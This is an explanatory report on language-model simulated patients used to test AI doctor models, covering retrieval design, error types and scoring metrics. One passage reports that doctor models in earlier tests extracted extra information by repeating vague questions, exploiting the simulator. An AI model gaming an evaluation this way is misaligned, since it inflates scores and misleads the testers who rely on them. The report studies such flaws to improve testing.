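# Simulated patients and users built on retrieval for testing language models: reliability, realism and limits

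## What a simulated patient is and why model testers use one

In research on artificial intelligence, a simulated patient is a computer program that plays a person with a medical complaint so that another program can interview it. Both are usually large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to the text they receive. The model being tested plays the doctor, and the simulator answers its questions using a record of the case, such as a hospital note or an actor's script. Researchers then compare the tested model's diagnosis with the one in the record, and they often read the transcript to see which questions the model asked. Researchers who study customer-service systems use simulated customers in much the same way.

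Since the 1960s, medical schools have trained people to play patients and called them "simulated patients" or "standardized patients", often interchangeably. "Standardized patient" is the clearer name for the human performer, which leaves "simulated patient" for the program.

### What an exam question leaves out

*An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reprints a question of the kind used in the United States medical licensing examination. The question describes a 61-year-old man with chest pain. Large or spicy meals make the pain worse, an antacid relieves it, exertion does not leave him breathless, and his electrocardiogram is normal. The candidate then picks the most likely cause from five options. Because the question already includes what a doctor would learn by interviewing the man, a model can choose acid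 reflux even if it would never have asked him about food.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, used 2,000 written cases to compare reading a case with questioning a simulated patient. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, chose the right diagnosis out of four in 82.0% of cases when it read the case and in 62.7% when it had to question the patient. Without the four options, it was right in 48.6% and 26.4% of cases respectively. When the researchers condensed the same conversations into a single paragraph, GPT-4's multiple-choice score rose to 66.9%, so roughly a fifth of the loss came from trouble combining facts scattered over many replies rather than from failing to ask for them.

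Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The tested model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question the patient or order examinations and tests for up to 50 turns before it must give a diagnosis. In the comparison condition, it receives the patient's whole script and every test result at once. All seven models scored 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points lower when they had to gather this information themselves, with partly correct diagnoses counted as successes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored highest with the complete case, at 83.9%, but came third when it ran the encounter itself, at 47.4%.

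Ravenda and colleagues call this drop the gathering loss and attribute it entirely to how the models acquire evidence. That explanation is probably too simple, given what Johri and colleagues found about scattered facts. The loss also includes failures to order a biopsy, which have nothing to do with talking to a patient. But another experiment is strong evidence that a model's questions matter. The researchers took the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models diagnose from them. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, with the same cases and simulated patient but different questions.

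### The human original

A standardized patient is someone trained to portray a patient "in realistic and repeatable ways", according to *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017), which dates the method to 1964. Its best-known setting is the objective structured clinical examination, in which candidates move through a series of short stations and meet a different case at each.

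Examiners expect these performers to portray the case as written. Each performer's portrayal has to be the same for every candidate and match that of any colleague playing the same case, because otherwise some candidates sit an easier exam. Performers also have to withhold some of the scripted answers until the candidate asks for them, since a candidate who hears about the family history unprompted has not shown any skill in getting it.

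People play patients well, though not perfectly. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, cite earlier work that put the accuracy of such portrayals at 93.4%. They then filmed performers in a Canadian licensing-track exam for doctors trained abroad. Six performers played a case of acute abdominal pain on parallel tracks. One volunteered details of the presenting complaint in all six filmed encounters, while the other five never did. Fatigue also matters. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, a review, describes a study in which the emotional workload of the role made the performances less reliable. The human standard one might use to judge a simulator is therefore somewhat uneven.

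Cost is the usual reason for replacing actors with simulated patients. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, report a fee of £115 per actor per half-day at two British medical schools. With the tutor's pay and overheads, a teaching session with actors came to £61.75 per student, compared with £33.48 for a talking program. Students rated their own progress somewhat higher after working with the actors. Testing a model takes far more conversations than teaching a class. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 conversations would need about 500 hours of human role-play and 650 hours of expert grading, whereas their automated version took two to three days and about 16 hours of experts' time.

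At the British rate, counting a half-day as three hours, 500 hours of acting would cost around £19,000. A large laboratory could pay that once, but it could not sensibly pay it, and wait for the sessions to be completed, every time an engineer changes a prompt.

### The whole record in the prompt: a framework from 2023

The simplest way to give a simulator its facts is to put the entire record into its prompt. Liao and colleagues did this in one of the early attempts to test models as doctors over several rounds of conversation. They split exam questions, like the one about the man with chest pain, into the patient's information and the final question. ChatGPT then wrote the patient's opening request ("What's causing my chest pain after eating?"). It also played the patient, and in each round it received the medical information, the conversation so far and the doctor model's latest question.

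The researchers noticed that the patient model, which had all the facts in front of it, revealed things the doctor had not asked about. In response, they prompted it to answer in what they called a "lazy" mode, limiting each reply to fewer than 15 words and one point of information, in colloquial language. The prompt served three rules: honesty (report no symptoms that the case does not contain), strictness (give no facts beyond the question), and everyday speech, which the researchers found also helped with strictness.

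Ravenda and colleagues argue for such rules because a patient who recites the whole script in reply to an open question turns the interview back into an exam question, and models that ask few questions do well.

Liao and colleagues measured the value of the interviews by having GPT-3.5 answer the final question from the information each one produced. On 1,127 questions from the MedQA collection, it scored 53.5% with the full information and 35.5% with only the opening request. With the interviews it scored between 37.3% and 40.2%, so the best interviewer closed about a quarter of the gap. The models were weak by present standards, but the simulated patient also limited the scores by giving out only one item per round. Cases held nearly eight items on average, so a doctor model that averaged 4.6 rounds could not have collected much more than half of them. This limit does not explain most of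 the shortfall, because the same model averaged 9.2 rounds when told to ask up to ten questions and scored only two points higher.

Giving the simulator the full case record is still common practice. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), for example, gives its simulator the structured case record and the dialogue so far at every turn, and instructs it not to add symptoms, medicines or test results of its own.

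### Retrieval: giving the simulator only what the question calls for

The other approach withholds most of the record from the simulator until a question calls for it. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and others formalized in 2020, does this by searching a store of text and giving the results to the model that writes the answer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*. An invented patient, Ana Brandt, can illustrate it. She is a 61-year-old school caretaker whose record mentions three weeks of swollen ankles, breathlessness when she lies flat, daily ibuprofen for a bad knee, a mother with diabetes and no history of smoking. The last page gives the diagnosis, heart failure.

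Before the conversation starts, software splits the record into short passages, called chunks. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, its embedding. This model is trained to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. Each embedding can be thought of as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A database stores the embeddings.

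When the tested model asks Ms Brandt whether she takes any painkillers, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the database returns the few passages whose lists are nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from the origin. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The line about ibuprofen should rank near the top, although it shares no words with the question and a plain keyword search would miss it. The software puts that line in the prompt with the question and usually the earlier conversation, and the simulator writes a reply in Ms Brandt's voice. *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to search an actor's dialogue script.

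One argument for retrieval is that hospital records are long, whereas an exam question runs to about a hundred words and needs no search. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes per patient. A language model generated questions and answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. Nine models then answered the questions, either with the most recent notes filling the prompt or with passages found by embedding search. The search did as well or better at surfacing the relevant facts, with 69% less text to process.

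For a simulated patient, controlling what the model can reveal matters at least as much as text length. Retrieval helps because the model cannot repeat a passage it has not received. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual psychiatric clinic, selective retrieval helped the simulated patient give relevant information when asked and reduced unsupported or premature disclosure.

The drawback is that the simulated patient's answers now depend on the search. If the search misses the relevant passage, the language model cannot make up for it, as Kim and colleagues point out. Irrelevant passages also do harm, according to work cited in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Cahoon and colleagues found that omission was the main weakness however the text reached the model. Even the best combination left out roughly a quarter of the facts that clinicians had verified,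 although 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers were supported by the record. Those models were answering questions about a patient, and a model told to play the patient may be more likely to invent details.

### Four ways for a reply to go wrong

Suppose the tested model asks Ms Brandt about chest pain, and the simulator replies that her chest hurts on the stairs, though nothing in her record supports this. This answer is an *invention*, and it may lead the tested model to consider the wrong disease. Inventions are hard to rule out because records have many gaps. For example, a real caretaker would know whether Ms Brandt keeps a dog, but her hospital notes probably don't mention it, and the simulator still has to answer if asked. Trainers of standardized patients prepare their performers for unexpected questions, and a simulator also needs a rule for handling them.

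A *contradiction* is a reply that conflicts with the record or with an earlier reply. For example, Ms Brandt mentions her daily ibuprofen in one answer, then says four questions later that she takes no medicines. Retrieval alone does not prevent this because each search is independent of the last, so the prompt also has to include the conversation history.

In *over-disclosure*, a simulated patient gives more information than the question called for, though all of it may be true. A patient asked how long her ankles have been swollen says three weeks, then also mentions her breathlessness, her ibuprofen use and her mother's diabetes. The tested model then gets credit for finding out three facts it never asked about.

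*Leakage* is the disclosure of something the patient could not or should not know. If Ms Brandt says on arrival that she has come about her heart failure, the model being tested no longer has to work out the diagnosis. Retrieval can make this worse, because the passage nearest in meaning to a question about breathlessness may well be the one that names its cause. Authors use the word inconsistently. Liao and colleagues wrote of "leakage" when their patient offered ordinary symptoms too freely, which is over-disclosure in the sense used above, so leakage rates from different studies may measure quite different things.

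### Fidelity, realism and predictive validity

A simulator that makes none of these errors has high *fidelity*, meaning its replies agree with the record. *MentalHospital* measures this by how much of the recorded evidence the patient can supply, how much of what it discloses is faithful to the record, and how often it introduces unsupported symptoms, experiences or explanations. A standard score for systems with retrieval, which Kim and colleagues describe as faithfulness, is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. This score can miss errors when the passages are out of date. If the search retrieves a medication list from five years ago, a reply can score perfectly and still misstate what the patient takes now.

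*Realism* is resemblance to the way real people behave in the same situation, and fidelity does not guarantee it. Limiting each reply to fifteen words and one fact is an exam convention that hardly resembles how frightened people talk. Lewis and colleagues make a related point about human performers, who follow the script closely in high-stakes exams but respond with more "authenticity and flexibility" in teaching. *VeriSim* (2026) measures fidelity and realism separately in its questionnaire, with yes-or-no items on invented symptoms and revealed diagnoses and a five-point scale for how human the replies sound.

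Even that scale has a limit, because raters see one conversation at a time. A polite, brief and articulate patient is believable, so raters can miss how unrealistic it is for a thousand patients to all be like that. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour, giving simulated users the same tasks that real users had brought to a chatbot. Medical researchers seldom have real consultations to compare with, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses dialogue with human performers instead, while acknowledging that this is not a perfect gold standard.

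*Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores earned with the simulator predict scores earned with real people. It is the property that matters most to a model tester and the hardest to check, because the test must also be run with people, as researchers did in an Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Neither of the other properties guarantees it. In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that over-cooperative simulated users pushed success rates above those reached with people. A simulator with this kind of error can still be useful. If the error raised every model's score by ten points, a developer could still tell which of two models was better, but not whether either was good enough to use with patients. If it raised some models' scores more than others, the ranking would be unreliable too.

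## A patient built by searching a script: the Peking University simulator

Dou and colleagues at Peking University published their simulated patient in 2024 as part of a project to train a language model to question patients in the order a doctor would. They needed patients who could answer whatever the model asked, and they argued that earlier simulators had too little information about symptoms to play the part well. Medical schools deal with this problem by giving actors who play patients a long script of questions and answers to memorize. The group gave GPT-4 a similar script and had it look up each answer.

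### Seventy-two cases from a textbook

The cases come from a Chinese textbook on examinations with standardized patients. Internal medicine and surgery supply 23 each, pediatrics 10, and gynecology and psychiatry 8 each. Each case has case information that reads like a hospital note, a dialogue script averaging 37.3 question-answer pairs, and a checklist for the graders averaging 7.3 symptom items, 2.8 medical tests and 1.7 diseases. The simulator searches the case information and the script but not the checklist.

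Dou and colleagues print part of one case, about a 36-year-old office worker who has felt nervous for more than two years and can't say why. According to her case information, she tried the antidepressant amitriptyline but stopped because she couldn't tolerate it. Her script covers her name, age, main complaint, suicidal thoughts (she has had none) and serious illnesses (annual checkups at work have found none). "Anxiety disorder" appears only in the checklist, so in this case a search cannot give the patient her own diagnosis.

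The scripts deliberately include minor symptoms that have little to do with the disease. If a script held only the important ones, every "yes" from the patient would be a clue, and a model could diagnose well by collecting them. With irrelevant symptoms included, the model has to judge which answers matter. These symptoms also give the simulator something to say when a doctor asks about a side issue, where it might otherwise make up an answer. However, the simulator's searches can return them instead of the important facts.

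### From the doctor's question to the patient's reply

Before the test, software cuts each patient's case information and script into pieces of at most 128 tokens, or around a hundred English words. It embeds the pieces with an OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, and keeps a separate database for each patient, so one patient's facts cannot appear in another's answers.

A script suits this kind of search well because each stored answer is paired with a question much like the one a doctor would ask. A doctor's question about high blood pressure should closely match the scripted question about it, whatever the answer says.

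During the conversation, the simulator embeds the last two rounds of dialogue and retrieves the four nearest pieces. It puts them in a prompt with the conversation history and the doctor's latest message, and GPT-4 writes the reply under five rules:

1. Answer the doctor's questions from the retrieved pieces and the conversation history, in no more than two sentences.
2. If the doctor recommends a test, give the result, or say that you don't know it if you haven't had the test.
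3. Reveal nothing about yourself unless the doctor asks.
4. If the doctor asks nothing, ask what disease you have and how to treat it.
5. End the conversation when it seems to be over.

The rules cover a missing test result but not a missing symptom. If the doctor asks about headaches and none of the four pieces mentions them, the rules don't specify whether GPT-4 should say no, say it doesn't know, or make something up. Later designers often settle this in the prompt. The simulated patient in *ProbMedTOD* (2026), for example, must deny any symptom its profile does not mention. That works reasonably well because the prompt contains the patient's whole profile. In a simulator that sees only four pieces, the same rule would make the patient confidently deny any symptom the search failed to find.

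The conversation lasts at most five rounds. Dou and colleagues chose this limit because the medical models they tested usually reached a diagnosis within two or three rounds.

### An illustrative conversation

The patient Marek Dolan and the search results below are invented. Dolan is a 47-year-old baker who has had pain under his right ribs for two days. It spreads to his right shoulder blade and gets worse after fried food. His urine has been the color of strong tea since yesterday. The script also mentions mild constipation, an old rash that spread up his arms, and stomach upset from coffee and beer. The checklist gives the diagnosis, a gallstone blocking the bile duct. The example ignores the five-round limit to keep to one question at a time.

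The tested model starts by asking where the pain is. Retrieval works as intended and returns the nearest piece of the script, which contains the question "Where does it hurt?" and its answer. GPT-4 then replies that the pain is under his ribs on the right.

Next the model asks, "And does it spread?" "It" is ambiguous here, so a search for these words alone could return the rash as easily as the pain. But the simulator searches with two rounds of dialogue, so the query also contains the words "pain" and "ribs". The piece about the shoulder blade is among the top four results, and Mr Dolan answers correctly.

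Some evidence suggests that earlier turns can help a search like this. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 factual questions into clues and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time to models that could search a collection of documents. They compared the answers with those given when the user asked the whole question at once. With plain embedding search, scores fell by 9.2 points (on a 100-point scale) when each search used only the latest message, and by 6.0 when it used all the user's messages so far. Keyword search did worse with more context, losing 3.6 points with the latest message and 6.5 with all of them. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) describes the trade-off, in which a short window can miss something said much earlier, while the full conversation brings in irrelevant turns.

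Two rounds is a reasonable compromise for a five-round conversation. In a follow-up paper, *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (2024), Dou, Zhang and colleagues say that two rounds give enough context for accurate retrieval, but they don't report measuring this. Another option is to have a language model rewrite the follow-up question as a complete one ("Does the pain under your ribs spread?") before searching, as in *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for retrieval in conversation.

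The tested model then asks Mr Dolan whether he has noticed any change when he goes to the toilet. His record mentions dark urine, but only at the end of a piece that is mostly about his pain and what he had for dinner, so the embedding of that piece mostly reflects those subjects. The search returns the constipation, a line about how often he gets up at night, and two pieces about the pain. GPT-4 replies that he is a little constipated but has noticed nothing else.

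This is a retrieval miss. The reply is false, even though it is consistent with every piece that GPT-4 received. The doctor model asked a good question but did not get the best clue to a blocked bile duct.

Retrieving eight pieces instead of four would make such misses rarer, but it would also give GPT-4 more facts that nobody had asked about. These records are short enough that the whole case would probably fit in the prompt, so the main benefit the search can offer is limiting which facts GPT-4 sees.

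### Answers that exist only in the conversation

Suppose the tested model now asks Mr Dolan how much alcohol he drinks, which his record doesn't include. GPT-4 could reply that it has no answer, but suppose it writes that he has a couple of beers most evenings. This invented answer goes into the conversation history but not into the database.

If the doctor asks how long he has been drinking like that, GPT-4 uses the earlier mention of beers in the conversation history to generate the answer "about ten years." The patient sounds consistent and believable, but the transcript now contains two made-up facts instead of one. These may steer the tested model's diagnosis toward alcohol-related damage to the pancreas. The mention of beers is also now in the last two rounds, so it enters the search query and can push pieces about his symptoms out of the search results.

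If the doctor instead asks whether anything upsets his stomach, the search returns the scripted line about coffee and beer. The conversation history now says he drinks beer most evenings, while the script says beer upsets his stomach. The rules require GPT-4 to use both sources but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. GPT-4 may contradict its earlier answer, or repeat the invented detail and contradict the script.

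The five-round limit leaves little time for such conflicts to surface. In longer conversations, a separate record of what the patient has claimed helps. The virtual patient in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) has a memory that records what it has told the clinician, including details missing from its original profile. This should reduce contradictions, but it also means that any detail the patient invents stays fixed for the rest of the appointment. The State-Aware Patient Simulator, a different system, sorts questions into types before it retrieves anything.

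Some of the same problems appear in the conversations Dou and colleagues print between five doctor models and the same simulated patient, a 22-year-old woman with appendicitis. One of the doctors, the Chinese medical model DISC-MedLLM, asks her whether the pain is constant, whether she has nausea, vomiting or diarrhea, and whether she or her family have had anything similar. She never says whether the pain is constant, but she denies four symptoms it had not asked about, including vaginal bleeding and pain behind the shoulders. Her reply is only two sentences long, so it obeys the length rule, but it breaks the rule against volunteering information. This is probably because a 128-token piece can hold several symptoms, and GPT-4 included them all.

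DISC-MedLLM then asks about meals, triggers, appetite and weight. The patient says that the pain is worse after fatty food and that she has lost five pounds. Neither fact appears in her conversations with the other four models. Her script is not in the paper, so these may be scripted answers to questions that only DISC-MedLLM asked. GPT-4 may also have made them up. Five pounds is a lot to lose in an illness that began three days ago, and the detail about fatty food may have come from DISC-MedLLM, which had just advised her to avoid oily food. DISC-MedLLM treats her answers as further support for a digestive problem and never mentions appendicitis.

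Her account of her tests also varies. She tells two models about her ultrasound, although neither had suggested one. A third recommends an ultrasound and blood tests, and she replies that she has had both but has no results yet. In the next round, the fifth and last, she quotes her white cell count. A real patient could also have to wait for results, but here the wait used up one of the model's five rounds.

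### Checklists and scores

Two doctors independently graded each conversation against the checklist, and Dou and colleagues averaged their marks. A model got credit for a symptom or test item only if it asked about it. It got credit for a disease if it named it, but offering four or more candidates at once counted as a failure. The score for each patient was the fraction of items the model got, so asking about two of eight symptom items gave 25%. The final score was the average over all 72 patients.

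The main result is for a version of Baichuan2, a Chinese open model with seven billion parameters, that the group had already trained on medical conversations. They trained it further on pairs of possible replies to prefer the one that better followed a doctor's flowchart: collect information, make a diagnosis or recommend tests, then explain the treatment. Its diagnosis score rose from 39.1% to 56.7%, its symptom score from 10.8% to 24.1%, and its test score from 26.3% to 41.1%. In the follow-up, a different way of choosing the preferred replies raised the diagnosis score to 67.5% on the same cases. All these models are small and old by now, and the scores are useful mainly for showing what this sort of test measures.

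With 72 patients, each case counts for 1.4 points, so the gain of 17.6 points is about 13 cases. The gain was 24 points in internal medicine but less than 10 in surgery. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same training raised the diagnosis score of a second model, Qwen, from 33.8% to 54.4%.

The diagnosis score also depends on how often a model declines to give a diagnosis. In the follow-up, Dou and colleagues found that DISC-MedLLM declined in 20.9% of cases. It scored 41.3% over all cases, about 15 points below the flowchart-trained model. When the researchers excluded the cases it had declined, it scored 54.1%, against 56.6% for the flowchart-trained model on the same patients, so most of the gap came from declined cases rather than worse diagnoses. A general chat version of Baichuan2, which declined 31.9% of the time, rose from 33.7% to 49.7% with the same adjustment.

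### How a simulator's mistake reaches the score

Dou and colleagues give no error rate for their simulator. The graders marked what the doctor model did, and their checklist had no item for a patient who invented a symptom or denied a real one. In discussing the limits of their approach, the researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes hallucinates and is not yet accurate enough for practical use, but they more likely mean the doctor model they trained than the simulator. The follow-up ends with a plan to reduce hallucinations through better preference data, and the doctor model is the one trained on such data. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the patient is.

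Because the checklist gives credit for asking, the simulator's mistakes affect the three scores differently. If Mr Dolan wrongly says that nothing has changed when he goes to the toilet, the tested model can still earn the symptom item. It may then miss the diagnosis, and the transcript will appear to show good questions and poor reasoning, even if the reasoning was sound given what the patient said.

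Over-disclosure has roughly the opposite effect, lowering a model's symptom score while improving its chance of a correct diagnosis. If the patient mentions nausea and vomiting unprompted, the model gets no credit for them, and a sensible doctor wouldn't ask about them again. This may be one reason the flowchart-trained model could name 56.7% of the diseases after asking about only 24.1% of the symptom items, though the five-round limit and the test results must also have contributed.

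*ATPO* (2026), a later method for training doctor models, uses a monitoring prompt that separates a patient who fails to answer a question covered by its facts from one who makes something up. A similar check on the Peking University simulator would have distinguished many of its retrieval misses from its inventions. *VeriSim*, another later study, gives some idea of how common inventions are. Its simulated patients had a hallucination rate of 24.2% when their replies were not checked. Checking the replies by prompt lowered the rate to 17.8%, and checking them against entries retrieved from a medical terminology database lowered it to 6.7%.

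For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test built on family-practice records, two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged 96.9% of the patient's replies consistent with the record. At that rate, about one conversation in seven would still contain a mistake within five replies, assuming errors are independent. None of these figures can replace the missing one, because the simulators use other models, records and prompts.

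Simulator errors might matter less than this suggests. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the doctor on 100 cases and changed only the model that played the patient. Diagnostic accuracy stayed within two percentage points. The choice of patient model therefore seems to matter little, but all the patients worked from the same notes under the same rules, so any error in the notes or rules would have affected all of them. And with only one doctor model, the experiment could not show whether simulator errors affect some doctor models more than others.

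In the Peking University simulator, the tested model's style may affect the patient's answers because the model writes part of the search query. Dou and colleagues observe that DISC-MedLLM spends most of each response on suggestions. The query includes two rounds of that text, so it consists largely of advice about diet and rest, with the actual question somewhere in the middle. A model that asks one short question at a time produces a much clearer query. The wordier model may therefore get worse answers from the same patient, and its lower diagnosis score would partly reflect the simulator's search. Dou and colleagues did not test for this. Comparing the four retrieved pieces with the full script after each question would show how often it happens.

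Rerunning the original test exactly may no longer be possible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the version that wrote the patient's replies. Anyone who tests a new doctor model on the 72 cases with a different patient model would also have to retest the old doctor models, because the new patient could account for part of any difference from the published scores.

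## Classifying the question before answering: the State-Aware Patient Simulator

The Peking University simulator runs the same search whether the doctor model asks a vague question, orders a blood test or makes small talk. In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) introduced the State-Aware Patient Simulator, which classifies each turn before looking anything up. The same Shanghai group had earlier put the whole record in the prompt and told the patient to be "lazy". The new simulator replaces that general instruction with a separate rule for each kind of turn.

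### Ten kinds of turn

A component called the state tracker sorts each doctor turn into one of ten types, which the researchers drew up from preliminary experiments. Six types cover questions and advice. A question is *effective* if it is specific and the record contains the answer, *ineffective* if it is specific but the record lacks the answer, and *ambiguous* if it is too vague. Advice gets the same three labels, because a doctor who recommends a chest X-ray is in effect asking for the result. The other types include demands that make no sense in an online consultation, off-topic remarks, and the end of the conversation.

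The tracker is a language model that answers up to three prompts in a row. It first identifies the turn's broad category. If the turn is a question or advice, the model then decides whether it is specific, meaning that it names at least a body part, symptom, sensation or situation. Questions about topics such as family history or past surgery always count as specific. If the turn is specific, the third prompt gives the model the whole record, with instructions to copy out the relevant text or report that there is none. This replaces similarity search. A model that reads the whole record should be less likely to miss a detail like Mr Dolan's dark urine, but the method only suits records short enough to reread at every turn.

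A memory bank holds the record, the response rule for each type of turn, and the conversation so far. A third component, the response generator, writes the reply from the rule for the current type, the conversation, and any text the tracker copied out.

The case of Ana Brandt, the invented caretaker with swollen ankles, illustrates the three routes a question may take. If the doctor model asks whether she gets breathless lying down, the tracker labels the question specific, finds the line about breathlessness in her record and passes it to the generator, which has her say yes. If the doctor asks "Where do you feel uncomfortable?", the researchers' example of an ambiguous question, the tracker stops at the second prompt. The generator receives nothing from the record, and Ms Brandt asks the doctor to be more specific. A question about chest pain is specific, but the third prompt finds nothing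 in her record, so the rule for ineffective questions applies and she says she has no chest pain.

The tracker uses only the latest turn and the record, not the earlier conversation, a weakness that the Peking University search avoids. If the doctor follows up on Ms Brandt's breathlessness with "How long have you had this?", the word "this" makes the question count as specific. But the only duration in her record is the three weeks her ankles have been swollen. The tracker may well copy that out, leaving the generator to detect that it belongs to a different symptom.

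### Why the patient refuses vague questions

The researchers added the refusals because doctor models in earlier tests had obtained more information by repeating vague questions. Repetition helps a model if the patient reveals a new fact each time it is asked to "Tell me more".

Many opening questions were ambiguous, but with refusals in place, the stronger models soon stopped asking them, while the weaker ones still asked some. On 50 hospital cases, 94.3% of the questions from Alibaba's QianWen were specific, compared with 90.6% from GPT-4 and 49.8% from InternLM, a smaller open model.

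The rule makes the patient less realistic. "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" is a reasonable opening question, and most people would answer it. A model that starts with broad questions and then narrows down, as many doctors do, wastes its first turns on this patient. The specificity score therefore partly measures how fast a model adapts to the simulator's rules.

### Scoring the patient

Liao and colleagues also score the patient. Two of their six measures check whether it steers a straying doctor back to the consultation. The other four concern information and mostly count shared words. In the formulas below, $P_i$ is the patient's reply at turn $i$, $G_i$ is the part of the record that answers the question, and $M$ is the whole record. Recall is the share of the reference text's words that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference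 text.

*Accuracy* is the average recall over the set $E$ of effective questions and advice, which contains $n_E$ turns:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{i\in E}\text{Recall}(P_i,G_i)$$

*Passivity* is meant to detect over-disclosure. It compares the reply with the whole record and with the relevant part:

$$\text{Passivity}=\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{i\in E}\big[\text{Precision}(P_i,M)-\text{Precision}(P_i,G_i)\big]$$

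*Honesty* covers the set $I$ of $n_I$ ineffective questions and advice. It is the share of replies containing at least one word from a fixed list $H$ of negative words:

$$\text{Honesty}=\frac{\text{replies in } I \text{ with a word from } H}{n_I}$$

*Caution* concerns what the patient gives away when the doctor has not asked an effective question. If $V$ is the set of those $n_V$ turns, a formula that fits this description is:

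$$\text{Caution}=1-\frac{1}{n_V}\sum_{i\in V}\text{Precision}(P_i,M)$$

Suppose Ms Brandt's whole record reads "ankles swollen three weeks, breathless lying flat, ibuprofen daily for bad knee, mother has diabetes, never smoked". The doctor asks about painkillers, so the relevant part is "ibuprofen daily for bad knee". She replies, "Ibuprofen daily for my knee, and my ankles are swollen." Her reply contains four of the five relevant words, so her accuracy is 0.8. Of the reply's ten words, six appear in the record and four in the relevant part, so her passivity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she had stopped at "knee", her passivity would have been 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

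The talkative reply therefore gets the higher score. But according to the text beside the formula, lower scores mean the patient reveals more. Because the relevant part comes from the record, the difference as printed can't fall below zero, and it grows as the patient volunteers more. Either the subtraction or the explanation is reversed, so anyone reusing the score would need to check which version the code computes.

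The paper is also unclear about which types of question the caution score covers. It applies the score to "ineffective inquiries", which elsewhere means specific questions that the record can't answer. But it also describes the score as checking for disclosure without any effective question, which would include vague questions. The second reading makes more sense, since vague questions had drawn out too much information. On that reading, if Ms Brandt answers a vague question with "Could you be more specific? My ankles are swollen", two of her nine words come from the record, so her caution score is 0.78.

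Counting words also gives patients lower scores for speaking naturally than for reciting the note. "I take ibuprofen every day because of my knee" fully answers the question about painkillers, but it matches only two of the five reference words, so it gets 0.4 for accuracy.

More seriously, the honesty score can count a reply as honest when it invents a symptom. Suppose the list contains "no", "not" and "never", and the doctor asks four questions that the record can't answer. Ms Brandt replies "No", then "I've never had that", then "Yes, on the stairs, but not when I rest", and then "Hard to say." Her honesty is 0.75 because the first three replies each contain a listed word, even though the third invents a symptom. The only reply counted as dishonest is "Hard to say", which invents nothing.

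### Four thousand questions, with people for comparison

To validate the simulator, the researchers took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient for ten rounds per case. At different points in these conversations, GPT-4 wrote questions of each preset type with suitable answers, and human reviewers corrected the answers and types. This produced 4,000 test questions, or eight per round. The researchers put these questions to the simulator, other simulated patients and people playing the patient.

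The State-Aware Patient Simulator came closer to the human role-players than the other simulators did, and it improved on plain GPT-4 on all six measures. Its scores varied less from round to round than the human role-players' scores, but it was slightly worse than them at identifying the type of question.

This is good evidence that sorting questions first helps a model follow the rules, but much weaker evidence of realism. The people were acting from a case file, and a model scores higher for refusing vague questions and denying unrecorded symptoms, which real patients may not do. The test questions also came from GPT-4 and were designed to fit the ten types, so they don't test how the tracker handles a turn that fits none of them or several at once.

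### When the record is silent

The rule for ineffective questions matters most because doctor models ask so many of them. GPT-4's questions were specific 90.6% of the time, but only 22.5% were effective. Both figures appear to be shares of all its questions. If so, about two-thirds of its questions were specific but had no answer in the record, and the denial rule, more than the record, would have determined most of the patient's replies.

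A re-implementation of the simulator, PatientHub's *SAPS*, includes a sample record of a 62-year-old woman who has had surgery on her soft palate. The record gives her blood counts, describes nodules under her jaw and reports tumor tissue in a lymph node. It doesn't mention whether she smokes, has lost weight or has trouble swallowing. A doctor might well ask about these, and under the rule she would deny all three.

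Real charts omit much of what patients would report. *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* compared patients' survey answers with their charts for nine symptoms. Charts mentioned pain for 75% of the patients who had it, but mentioned each of the other symptoms for between 4% and 36% of the patients who had them. Suppose 50 out of 100 patients have a symptom, and charts record it for 36% of those 50 and for none of the others. Then 82 charts don't mention the symptom, and 32 of those belong to patients who have it. Even on these favorable assumptions, if simulated patients denied the symptom whenever their chart didn't mention it, 39% of their denials would be false.

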